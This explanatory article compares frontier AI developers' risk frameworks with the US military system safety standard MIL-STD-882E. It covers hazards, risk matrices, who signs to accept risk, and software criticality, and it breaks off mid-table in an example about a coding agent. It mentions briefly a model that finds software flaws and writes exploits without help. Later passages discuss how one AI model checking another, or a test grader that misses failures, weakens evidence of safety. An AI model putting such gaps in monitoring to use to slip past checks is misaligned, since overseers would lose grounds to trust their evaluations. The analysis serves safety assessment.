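# Frontier AI risk frameworks compared with formal system safety hazard analysis

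## Hazards, risks and capability thresholds

Companies that build the most capable AI models decide whether a model is safe enough to develop further or release mainly by testing what it can do. Most of the leading companies now publish their rules for this decision in a document such as a Responsible Scaling Policy, a Preparedness Framework or a Frontier Safety Framework. The term "frontier framework" covers all of these documents. Engineers who build weapons, aircraft and spacecraft make the same kind of decision using a discipline called system safety. They list the conditions under which the system could hurt someone, rate each by how bad and how likely the harm would be, reduce the risks they can, and have a named official accept the risks that remain.

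### Frontier models and frontier frameworks

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model, able to write, program and answer questions across many subjects, that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026), a survey of the science guided by more than 100 experts, gives a similar definition in its glossary. As the most capable models improve, a model that counted as frontier two years ago may no longer qualify.

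A frontier framework sets out how a developer will test frontier AI models for severe risks and respond to the results. It usually centers on an if-then commitment. If tests show that a model has reached a described level of ability, known as a capability threshold, the company must apply stronger safeguards or stop. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a model that could meaningfully help novices make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Once a model reaches that level, the developer tightens security, controls how it deploys the model and monitors use in real time.

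The frameworks leave most everyday harms to other company policies. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes the risks that belong in a framework. The harm would be severe and widespread, there is a credible path to it, and it could happen too fast to stop or be impossible to undo. The model must also add to the danger that existing tools already pose, which is called marginal risk.

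METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a frontier AI risk framework in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one that September, and OpenAI published a beta version of its own before the end of the year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Six signatories, including Mistral AI, had not, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

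Some leading AI developers still have no risk framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine leading developers on evidence up to June 2026, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had one. The institute told the other four (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) to publish one. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came near a red line. Frameworks change often, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's. They are also ceasing to be purely voluntary, since California now requires large developers to write, publish and follow one.

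### System safety and its vocabulary

System safety considers the whole system in its surroundings. Its aim, according to the US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012), is to eliminate hazards where possible and minimise the remaining risk, from first design through to disposal. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) describe how this works for a system such as an autopilot. Engineers first describe its environment, which consists of the aeroplane, the weather, the sensors and how they fail, and the pilots. They state what the autopilot has to achieve there. Then they look for circumstances that could lead to harm, such as the nose pitching down without a command, write requirements to prevent them, and check that the requirements cover every hazard they identified. Only then do they design, build and test the system, and finally make the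 case for putting the aircraft into service. In Bloomfield and Rushby's account, the problem lies in requirements that missed or misjudged a hazard; they say no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that engineers built what they had specified. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the design did not deal with a fault in a single sensor.

An electric garage door illustrates the vocabulary of system safety. The **hazard** is a heavy door that closes under power while someone may be standing beneath it. This condition is a hazard whether or not an accident ever happens. If the door comes down on a child, that is an **accident**, which the military standard calls a mishap. **Severity** is how bad the accident would be, from a bruise to a death. **Probability** is how often to expect it over a stated period or number of uses. **Risk** combines severity and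 probability. A **safeguard** is anything that reduces the risk, such as a beam of light across the opening that reverses the motor when something blocks it. **Residual risk** is the risk that remains with the beam in place.

Some invented figures show how the parts fit together. Say a door closes 1,000 times a year, and in one closing out of 1,000 someone is underneath. With no safeguard, it hits someone about once a year:

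1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1

Now add a beam that fails one time in 10,000. The expected rate for one door falls to one strike in 10,000 years:

1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000

Across a million doors, that rate still means about 100 strikes a year, and somebody has to decide whether that is tolerable. The beam does not make a strike less severe, though a weaker motor would. The multiplication also assumes that the beam is no more likely to fail when someone is standing under the door. If a family mounts both halves of the sensor on the ceiling because the door kept reversing for no reason, they remove the safeguard for every closing, and the figure of one in 10,000 no longer applies to their garage.

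A **threat model** describes how an ability could lead to harm, including who acts and how. For the garage door, a burglar might record the radio signal from the owner's remote control, replay it at night and walk into the house. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), writing from the safety engineering side in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think the AI field's "threat model" is close to what international safety standards call a hazardous event, an event that can cause harm. The two are similar, but a threat model in a frontier framework usually includes someone acting on purpose, while the garage door can close on a child without anyone intending harm.

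The two fields define some of the same terms differently. Bengio and colleagues define a hazard as an event or activity that could cause harm, whereas system safety defines it as a condition. Definitions of risk vary even more. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) define it as the possibility that an undesired event will occur, and note that other standards define it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives or as the combination of probability and severity. The engineering definitions, of a hazard as a condition and risk as probability combined with severity, are the useful ones for comparing the two approaches because they distinguish things that AI companies often conflate.

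### What a model can do, and what can go wrong

A rule requiring a light-beam sensor on any garage door with a motor above a certain force would be a capability threshold. The rule would be sensible and easy to check, since a technician can measure the motor's force on a workbench, away from the garage. But it would not account for whether children play in the driveway.

The distinction matters more for AI, because testing a model in isolation often provides the best evidence available. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws across virtually every major operating system and web browser in 2026. It wrote working code to exploit them without human guidance, at a cost that could be under $50 a run. The table shows this finding under each description, and the scenarios in the middle column are illustrations.

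| Description | The same fact in these terms | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them unaided. | More training, or better tools around the model |
| Threat model | A criminal gang gets access, has the model break into a hospital's computers, and demands a ransom. | Who can get access, and what they want |
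| Hazard | An AI agent with this ability runs with a connection to live networks, where many machines have unpatched flaws. | Cutting the connection, or patching the machines |
| Risk | Break-ins of this kind would do so much damage, and so many are likely in a year. | Any of the above, and how well the victims recover |

Anthropic's tests established only the capability. The low price affects the probability, since cheap attacks encourage more attempts, but it isn't enough to estimate the number of break-ins per year. The rows can also change independently. The hazard would shrink if every hospital patched its software and grow if an engineer mistakenly connected a test machine to the internet, but in both cases the model and its test scores would stay the same.

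The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that crossing a capability threshold does not guarantee harm in the planned deployment; it marks the point where closer assessment should begin. The forum also describes a separate threshold, applied after safeguards are in place, for judging whether the company can release the model or continue training it. This is a judgement about residual risk, much as a system safety engineer would make it, but Bengio and colleagues observe that frontier frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk, unlike the practice in aviation or nuclear power. METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve frameworks.

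Developers have decent reasons for starting from capability. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a nuclear plant has a single purpose, while a frontier model has as many uses as people can think of. Developers also want rules ready for abilities that no model yet has, and they lack a long record of component failures from which to calculate rates. The safety engineers Bloomfield and Rushby agree that the early steps of their method are hard to apply to a model whose eventual uses are unknown. But they hold that hazards lie in the environment and that it makes little sense to discuss safety without specifying one. They note that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular aircraft. They also complain that the Seoul commitments assume worst cases without explaining how those cases were chosen.

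Feakins and colleagues make a related criticism of the safety cases AI researchers have drafted so far. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In aerospace, this argument rests on engineering decisions made throughout the product's life. Feakins and colleagues think the AI versions tend to rest on the developer having looked for dangerous behaviour just before release and found none.

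The claim that a model's surroundings are unknown is strongest when thousands of other businesses will build the model into their own products. No developer can list the hazards of every bank and hospital in advance. But a developer does know its own test environments, its internal uses and the service it runs for customers, so the argument for leaving out a list of hazards is much weaker there.

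### Safety and security

System engineers distinguish between safety and security, while AI companies tend to merge them. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, safety concerns the harm a system may do to its environment, and security concerns the harm the environment may do to the system. For example, a garage door coming down on a child is a safety failure, and a burglar copying the remote is a security failure.

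AI companies use "safety" to cover both malicious misuse and malfunction. The glossary by Bengio and colleagues likewise defines an AI system as safe if it is unlikely to cause harm in either way. "Security" has a narrower meaning, resistance to technical interference such as a cyberattack. In frontier frameworks it mostly means protecting a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, from theft. Eleven of the twelve frameworks METR studied include measures to prevent such theft.

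The wide usage has some logic, because a single chain of events can include both an attack on the system and harm the system does to the world, which engineers treat separately. A thief might copy a model's weights, strip out the safeguards and use the model to attack a power grid. A company that wants to prevent the attack on the grid has to care about the theft.

Still, there is a reason to distinguish accidents from attacks. Unlike a worn sensor, an attacker chooses when to act and adapts to defences, so past attack rates are a poor guide to future ones. Even in defence, Feakins and colleagues note, safety cases and security cases have historically been separate. The military standard defines a "mishap" as an event that causes unintentional harm, which leaves a terrorist's deliberate use of a chatbot outside the ordinary sense of the word. Much of the effort in frontier frameworks goes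 to this kind of deliberate misuse. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise the Seoul commitments for focusing on malicious users and so overlooking harm from AI that is not very good at its job.

The idea of borrowing from older industries is about as old as the frameworks. In 2023 Koessler and Schuett reviewed ten risk assessment techniques used elsewhere and urged AI companies to adopt them. They strongly recommended the risk matrix, a table that combines severity and probability into a level of risk. They also encouraged companies to try Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which identifies unsafe control and missing feedback and doesn't require probabilities. They warned that these techniques would not be enough for catastrophic risks from AI.

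How much of system safety practice AI companies should adopt depends on three questions. The first is which dangers a hazard analysis would list but tests of a model's capabilities would miss, and vice versa. The second is where probability estimates fail, since a garage door manufacturer can count accidents across a million doors, while an AI developer may be trying to prevent something that has never happened. The third is who should accept the risk that remains. The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation, so under its standard a particular official decides. The Future of Life Institute found that AI companies' frameworks sometimes lack clear decision authority.

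## The US military standard MIL-STD-882E and the officials who accept risk

American weapons programmes follow the standard MIL-STD-882E to find hazards, rate them and record who accepts the remaining risk. The Department of Defense published the first edition in July 1969. *Update on Revisions to MIL-STD-882* (Smith, 2008) describes it as the department's first system safety standard and as a "bible" for programmes that develop and buy military equipment.

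The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882D System Safety* (2000) came out of a drive to simplify government purchasing and left out the descriptions of individual safety tasks. It already required the appropriate authority to accept any remaining risk. In 2012 the department restored the task descriptions at the request of government and industry. It also raised the dollar limits and added a probability level for eliminated hazards.

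The 2012 edition is still in force, with a Change 1 dated September 2023. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), an entry in a commercial catalogue of standards, lists that version as the most current. According to Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, the main addition in Change 1 concerns harm to civilians, and the rest is mostly clearer wording and updated references. Her list of changes includes no new loss figures, so the 2012 dollar limits appear to stand. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that the Air Force would draft a successor, 882F, if the group recommended one and the Defense Standardization Council approved.

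The addition on civilians widens the standard's scope, since mishaps are by definition unintentional but weapons are built to do harm. According to *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), Change 1 defines civilian harm as death, injury and damage to civilian objects resulting from military operations during hostilities. The action plan behind the change called for safety reviews to consider features such as a way to abort a weapon after launch or reduce the size of its explosion. This gives engineers reason to consider bystanders whom a weapon could kill while working correctly.

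### The eight steps

The Department of Defense sets out eight steps. They normally run in this order, though engineers may need to go back and repeat some.

1. The program manager, who is the government official responsible for one system, and the contractor write down how they will manage hazards. Their plan covers the safety requirements that apply, the way they will track hazards, and how the proper officials will accept risks.
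2. Engineers search systematically for hazards in the hardware, the software, the points where people and equipment meet, and the setting where the system will operate. They use accident records and experience with similar systems, and they cover the system's whole life, including its disposal.
3. They rate each hazard by the severity and probability of the mishap it could cause. They do this for every mode of the system, since a missile in storage presents different dangers from a missile in flight.
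4. They list possible safeguards and estimate how far each would reduce the risk.
5. They choose safeguards, weighing cost, feasibility and effectiveness, and put them in place. They report progress at the programme's technical reviews.
6. They check that every chosen safeguard is present and that it works, by analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection.
7. The proper official accepts the remaining risk. This has to happen before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to the hazard.
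8. Once the system is in service, the program office looks out for new hazards, accidents, and changes in how people use it. If a risk turns out to be higher than the official believed, an official must accept it again at the new level.

A contract that invokes the standard makes these steps and the definitions mandatory. It can also require specific analyses, such as a preliminary hazard list early in the design or a study of several systems working together. The contractor must perform only the analyses that the contract names.

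In this process, tests of an AI model's abilities would be one kind of evidence for the second and third steps.

### Rating a hazard

Engineers first place the possible mishap in one of four severity categories. Meeting any one of the criteria in a row is enough.

| Severity category | People | Environment | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant, irreversible damage | $10 million or more |
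| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put three or more people in hospital | Significant, reversible damage | $1 million to under $10 million |
| 3 Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one day of work | Moderate, reversible damage | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| 4 Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no day of work | Minimal damage | Under $100,000 |

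A fire that destroys a $10 million radar but hurts nobody is therefore catastrophic, and so is an accident that kills one mechanic. The financial loss includes repairs, cleanup, the cost of injuries and any likely fines. The top category has no upper limit, so an accident that killed ten thousand people would be in the same category as one that killed a single mechanic.

Probability has six levels. The standard defines them in words, and an appendix adds example numbers as guidance.

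| Probability level | Over the life of one item | Across the whole fleet | Example number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | Likely to happen often | Happens continuously | 1 in 10 or more |
| B Probable | Will happen several times | Will happen frequently | From 1 in 100 to below 1 in 10 |
| C Occasional | Likely to happen at some time | Will happen several times | From 1 in 1,000 to below 1 in 100 |
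| D Remote | Unlikely but possible | Unlikely, but reasonable to expect | From 1 in 1,000,000 to below 1 in 1,000 |
| E Improbable | So unlikely that engineers can assume it won't happen | Unlikely but possible | Below 1 in 1,000,000 |
| F Eliminated | Cannot happen | Cannot happen | None |

The example numbers mean little until a programme states what it is counting. The standard treats probability as a number of mishaps over some amount of exposure, which could be flight hours, missile firings, miles driven, years of service or the life of one item. Suppose a fault destroys an aircraft once in every two million flight hours. Per flight hour, the probability is well below one in a million:

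1/2,000,000 = 0.0000005

That is level E. But if each aircraft flies 8,000 hours before it retires, the probability over one aircraft's life is much greater:

8,000/2,000,000 = 1/250

That is level C. The two calculations use the same fault and aircraft and differ only in the unit of exposure, so the standard requires each programme to record the numerical definitions it uses.

The department generally prefers figures from representative data. Where no such data exist, engineers rely on the verbal descriptions, which is proper practice under the standard. An AI developer rating a harm that has never occurred would usually have no such data.

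The severity category and probability level together form a code, such as 1D for a catastrophic mishap with a remote probability. The risk matrix converts the code into a risk level.

| | 1 Catastrophic | 2 Critical | 3 Marginal | 4 Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
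| D Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| F Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

The aircraft fault is a medium risk when the programme counts flight hours and a high risk when it counts aircraft lifetimes. In the left-hand column, a hazard that could kill someone is rated at least medium until it is removed. A programme may use different definitions or a different matrix if it derives them from these tables and gets formal approval. Software has a separate rule because engineers cannot estimate its failure rate from past data as they can for hardware.

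### Choosing safeguards

The standard ranks safeguards from most to least effective. Engineers should move down the ranking only when the more effective options are not feasible or do not reduce the risk enough.

An invented example shows the difference between them. An armoured troop carrier has a heavy steel ramp at the back, which a hydraulic cylinder raises and lowers. If the hose to the cylinder bursts while the ramp is up, the ramp can fall on a soldier. In order of preference, the engineers could:

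1. Design the hazard out. A door hinged at the side would leave nothing overhead to fall.
2. Change the design to make the accident less likely or less severe. They could replace the cylinder with a screw drive that holds its position without power, or make the ramp lighter.
3. Add a protective device, such as a valve that closes when the pressure drops and traps the fluid in the cylinder.
4. Add a warning, such as a horn that sounds when the pressure starts to fall.
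5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. The crew could paint a line around the ramp and teach soldiers to stay behind it.

The standard advises programmes to avoid relying on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment alone where the mishap could be catastrophic or critical. A painted line does not protect a tired soldier who has forgotten the training, whereas a side door does. However well signs, training and similar measures work, they can never move a hazard to level F, which is reserved for eliminated hazards, because the heavy ramp is still there.

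The ranking allows for judgement about what is feasible. Engineers must reduce the risk to the lowest acceptable level within the constraints of cost, schedule and performance. For example, the programme could reject a side door if it were too narrow for troops to get out quickly under fire.

Each hazard has an entry in a hazard tracking system, which both the contractor and the government can read. The entry records the hazard and the mishap it could cause, the safeguards engineers considered and those they chose, the evidence that the chosen safeguards work, and every decision to accept the risk. It also records several risk assessments separately. Initial risk is the first assessment, kept unchanged as a baseline. Target risk is the level the program manager plans to reach. Event risk applies to a particular version of the system during a particular event, such as a test.

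### Who signs for the risk

MIL-STD-882E defers to other Department of Defense rules on which officials can accept risk. *DoD Instruction 5000.88 Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020) assigns each risk level to a rank of official, so accepting a greater risk requires a more senior official.

| Risk level | Official who may accept it | Must the user representative agree? |
|---|---|---|
| High | Component acquisition executive, who oversees development and buying for a whole service or agency, or the defense acquisition executive, who does so for the department | Yes |
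| Serious | An official at the level of program executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes | Yes |
| Medium | Program manager | No |
| Low | Program manager | No |

The lead systems engineer, who works for the program manager, must document the acceptance of a risk before people face the hazard. When several military services share a program, the officials who accept risk come from the service that leads it. Program reviews and decisions to field the system must cover the status of every serious and high risk.

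The user representative speaks for the people who will be exposed to the risk. When a system enters service, this is the command or agency that formally represents its users. For a test or other event, it is the one responsible for the people, equipment and environment exposed. The representative takes part throughout the system's life and must formally agree before an official accepts a serious or high risk. The standard also requires the representative to be at a level equivalent to that official's. This makes refusal more realistic, since a junior officer might find it hard to block a senior executive's decision.

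This protection has limits. A medium risk can still involve a death, and the program manager can accept it without the user representative's formal agreement. The representative also belongs to the military, and people who live beside a test range have no representative. They depend on the responsible command to consider them.

The Pentagon considers formal risk acceptance essential to any system safety standard. Federal policy favours standards from outside government where they are practical, so the working group that Hales describes looked for a replacement for 882E. It identified 31 candidates and listed ten elements a replacement must have, including a formal requirement for risk acceptance. Only one, GEIA-STD-0010 Rev A from the engineering body SAE International, seemed viable enough to evaluate in full. The group rejected it in December 2022. Among other faults, the standard had no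 mandatory risk matrix, too little information on who may accept risk, and no requirement for approval before people face a hazard.

### The acquisition reforms

Since late 2025 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has been reorganising some of the offices in this chain. Its *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* gives portfolio acquisition executives authority to direct programmes, move money and adjust a system's features. The Air Force gave this title to all its program executive officers from 4 July 2026, according to AFACPO's notice *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026). DefenseScoop's *Portfolio executives describe changing roles as Air Force completes acquisition overhaul* (2026) counts 17 new portfolios, including bombers and propulsion. Program managers are still responsible for individual platforms.

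Instruction 5000.88, which assigns the signatures, is dated November 2020 and has no amendments, according to the Department of War's *DoW Instructions*, an official list with entries up to the end of August 2026. The instruction refers to the "program executive officer-level", which is the level of the new executives. In the Air Force, serious risks therefore most likely go to the portfolio acquisition executive. AFACPO treats the two titles as synonymous in its process guide until the underlying policy changes.

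Some of the largest programmes fit the old chain less well. General Dale White, who oversees the Sentinel missile, the F-47 fighter and the B-21 bomber, reports directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Meink Lays Out New Vision for Acquisition*. The 2020 instruction has no separate entry for his position.

The definition of the user representative is also out of date. For systems entering service, the 2012 text relies on the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System to designate the representative. The department replaced that process in January 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. Users still need a representative, but the procedure for choosing one needs rewriting.

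The reforms are in some tension with the safety rules. DefenseScoop reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth criticised the old program offices for slow, risk-averse chains of approval. The reforms move decisions down to the new executives, while the safety rules deliberately send decisions about greater risks to more senior officials. A service can do both if it keeps contract approvals separate from decisions about risks to life, but officials under pressure to deliver quickly will have less patience for delays caused by safety decisions.

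### The ramp, from 1D to 1E

Some invented figures for the troop carrier show how a design change moves the signature. The programme plans to buy 1,000 vehicles and measures probability over the life of one vehicle. Engineers estimate that the hose will burst with the ramp raised in one vehicle lifetime out of 50. When it does, the chance that a soldier is underneath is one in 100:

1/50 × 1/100 = 1/5,000

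A probability of one in 5,000 falls within level D, and the accident could kill, so the initial code is 1D, which is a serious risk. Before the programme could field the vehicle with this ramp, an official at the level of program executive officer would have to sign to accept the risk, and a user representative of equal rank would have to agree.

The engineers replace the hydraulic cylinder with the screw drive. Now the ramp falls only if the screw's thread strips, which they expect in one vehicle lifetime out of 20,000:

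1/20,000 × 1/100 = 1/2,000,000

The new figure is below one in a million, so the code becomes 1E and the risk becomes medium. Across the fleet, the expected number of deaths falls from 0.2 to 0.0005. The ramp weighs as much as before and would still kill anyone it hit, so the severity category stays at 1.

A simplified tracking record for the hazard might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
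| Hazard | A heavy raised ramp depends on one hydraulic hose, above a space where soldiers walk. |
| Mishap | The ramp falls and kills a soldier. |
| Initial risk | 1D, serious |
| Target risk | 1E, medium |
| Safeguards considered | Side door, screw drive, shut-off valve, horn, painted line |
| Safeguard chosen | Screw drive |
| Verification | Strength calculations for the thread, load tests of the drive, and inspection of the finished vehicles |
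| Acceptance | The program manager signs for 1E before soldiers use the vehicle. |

The program manager can now accept the risk without the user representative's formal agreement. This gives the manager a good reason to make the ramp's design safer, because doing so also means one less decision to take to a senior official.

It also gives the manager a reason to favour an optimistic estimate. No programme can test a ramp for 20,000 vehicle lifetimes, so the figure for the thread depends largely on calculation. If the engineers had instead estimated one failure in 9,000 lifetimes, giving one death in 900,000 lifetimes, the code would have stayed at 1D and the more senior official would still have had to sign. The program manager is accountable for cost and schedule, and the engineers making the estimate work on the manager's programme.

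The rules offer some protection against choosing a hazard's probability for convenience. The contractor and the government can both see the tracking record, including the initial rating. Instruction 5000.88 also provides for independent technical review teams that report directly to the component acquisition executive, who approves their members to keep the teams free of the program office's influence. But these teams look for any critical technical problem, and the instruction does not require them to recheck every hazard's probability.

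Experience in service can also correct the estimate. If threads began to strip after three years because of sand in the drive, the program office would have to reassess the hazard. If the rating returned to 1D, the decision would go back up to the program executive officer's level, and the user representative would again have to agree.

### Acceptable risk as a decision

The matrix shows who may accept the risk of the ramp, but not whether the risk is acceptable. Under the standard, that depends on whether the official is willing to accept it. Engineers can estimate the chance of a death at one in two million, but the official's decision also depends on what they think the vehicle is worth and what another safeguard would cost.

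The matrix also does not prohibit any level of risk. The component acquisition executive may accept even a hazard coded 1A, which could kill and is likely to cause mishaps often, if the user representative agrees. Under the standard, one official might accept the ramp during a war, when troops need vehicles at once, and another might reject the same ramp in peacetime.

Like frontier frameworks, which typically set no numerical limit on risk, MIL-STD-882E has no figure for AI companies to copy. It does specify in advance who decides whether to accept a risk. For the greater risks, an official of equal rank who represents the people exposed must also agree. The government must keep the documents behind each decision for the life of the system, so an investigator can later find out what the official knew when signing.

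One argument for a fixed limit is that it would stop an enthusiastic official from accepting an extreme risk, since the officials in this chain are also responsible for delivering the weapons. But a limit is only as good as the estimates it applies to, and a named person can consider doubts that a single number doesn't show. The military system is also vulnerable to bad estimates. The aircraft fault described earlier would go to the program manager if the program counted flight hours, and to the component acquisition executive if it counted aircraft lifetimes.

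## How the military standard handles software whose failure rate is unknown

Engineers could calculate how long the thread on the troop carrier's screw drive would last. They would have no comparable figure for software that decided when to lower the ramp, because past data is lacking and, according to MIL-STD-882E, developers generally write software for one particular application. The Department of Defense therefore does not rate software by severity and probability alone.

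Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, point out that software does not wear out. Its faults are present from the first day, and it fails when an input reaches one of them. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, add that engineers can build a mechanical part stronger than it needs to be. Software has no such margin, because particular combinations of events make it fail, not excessive load.

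The department's substitute keeps severity but replaces probability with the degree of control that the software has over hardware.

### From control to required work

Engineers first list the software functions that could contribute to an accident, then put each one in one of five control categories. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Control category | What the software can do | Example on the troop carrier |
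|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | It controls potentially dangerous hardware, and nothing can reliably detect a problem and step in to prevent an accident. | It lowers the ramp by itself, too fast for anyone to stop it. |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | It controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to step in. Or it displays information on which an operator must act immediately. | It lowers the ramp by itself, but a separate sensor can stop the motor. |
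| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | It issues commands that a person or another system must complete, with several independent protections for each hazardous condition. Or it supplies information for critical decisions, with similar protections. | It requests lowering, a soldier presses a button to confirm, and two separate sensors can stop the motor. |
| 4 Influential | It supplies safety-related information, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident. | It shows how worn the screw drive is. |
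| 5 No safety impact | It neither controls such hardware nor supplies safety information. | It records the driver's working hours. |

Next, they combine the control category with the severity category of the worst accident the function could contribute to, which gives a software criticality index from 1 to 5.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
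| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

This table looks like the risk matrix but does not measure risk, since it leaves out how likely an accident is. An index of 1 means that engineers must do more work on the software, not that the design is unacceptable. The amount of work is called the level of rigor.

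| Index | Level of rigor | Risk level if the work is unspecified or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and test safety in depth | High |
| 2 | Analyse the requirements, architecture and design, and test safety in depth | Serious |
| 3 | Analyse the requirements and architecture, and test safety in depth | Medium |
| 4 | Test safety | Low |
| 5 | None, once safety engineers confirm that the function does not affect safety | Not a safety matter |

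The right-hand column prevents a programme from treating a lack of evidence about its software as evidence of low risk. If the programme doesn't finish the work for index 1, engineers must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The program manager then either pays for the work or prepares a formal assessment so that one of the most senior acquisition officials can accept a high risk.

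When the programme does finish the work, the results become evidence for an ordinary risk assessment. A non-mandatory appendix to MIL-STD-882E gives example criteria for a software defect that could contribute to a catastrophic or critical accident. Engineers count the remaining independent interlocks (devices that block a dangerous action) or human actions that could prevent the accident. The risk is high with none, serious with one, medium with two, and low with three. Counting barriers is easier than estimating a failure rate, but it gives a weak barrier the same weight as a strong one.

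### Why testing cannot supply the missing number

Suppose engineers run the software many times without a failure. If it fails on a fraction p of trials, and each trial is independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, they set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is close to:

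p = 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean record this long would turn up less than one time in 20. To show that software fails less than once in a million trials, which is where the "improbable" level begins, engineers need about three million clean trials:

3/0.000001 = 3,000,000

A single failure along the way raises the requirement to about 4.7 million.

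Aircraft software has to meet a much stricter limit. Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight. In testing, a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

One way engineers have tried to get around this is to fix bugs, plot how fast the failure rate falls, and extend the line. Butler and Finelli did this for a program whose failure rate had dropped from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% after six fixes. By that projection, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft limit, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Fixes can also introduce new faults, so strictly, a developer who retrains an AI model has to start counting clean trials again.

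Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each version fails once in a million runs and they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Over an hour at one run per second, the chance of a wrong vote would be about one in 100 million. Without independence, it could be as high as one in 100. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, and different programmers make mistakes on the same ones. The same doubt about independence applies to using one AI model to check another, especially if both were trained on similar data.

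A good record does not help much either. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who starts with no view about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running for another 1,000. If a development method has succeeded on all ten earlier projects, the same kind of reasoning gives it 11 chances in 12 of succeeding on the next:

(10 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 11/12

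That would be encouraging for most purposes, but not for the software that flies an airliner.

Computers have since become much faster, and a company can run thousands of copies of an AI agent at once. Three million short trials may now be only a matter of money. But in Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, the two return to the question and argue that cheap simulation moves the doubt elsewhere, to whether the test setup is realistic and whether the program that marks the results can recognise a failure. Suppose the marking program catches only one dangerous output in ten. Three million trials with no reported failure then support a much weaker claim:

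3/(3,000,000 × 1/10) = 1/100,000

The trials must also resemble the work the software will do in service. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that nobody knew how to convert results from one setting to another. Testing can still support modest claims. About 3,000 representative trials without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below one in 1,000.

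The level of rigor doesn't supply the missing failure rate. Careful analysis removes faults and gives engineers more confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that there was little hard evidence of how well such prescribed practices work. They report that some specialists reject probabilities for design faults altogether, as a waste of effort and an invitation to self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini reply that anyone who prefers one set of practices to another must believe it leads to fewer accidents, which is already a claim about probability. They are right that the uncertainty remains whether or not anyone puts a figure on it. But if the available figure is a guess, rules based on how much control the software has at least give the program manager less room to choose a convenient one.

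### A coding agent and an infusion pump

An invented example shows how the method would treat an AI system. A manufacturer uses a coding agent, an AI model that writes and edits software, to maintain the program inside its hospital infusion pumps, which feed drugs into patients' veins. A bad change could cause a fatal overdose, so the severity is catastrophic. Each pump also has two separate circuits that measure the flow, and either one can stop the pump.

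| Arrangement | Control category | Index | Required work | Risk if the work is not done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
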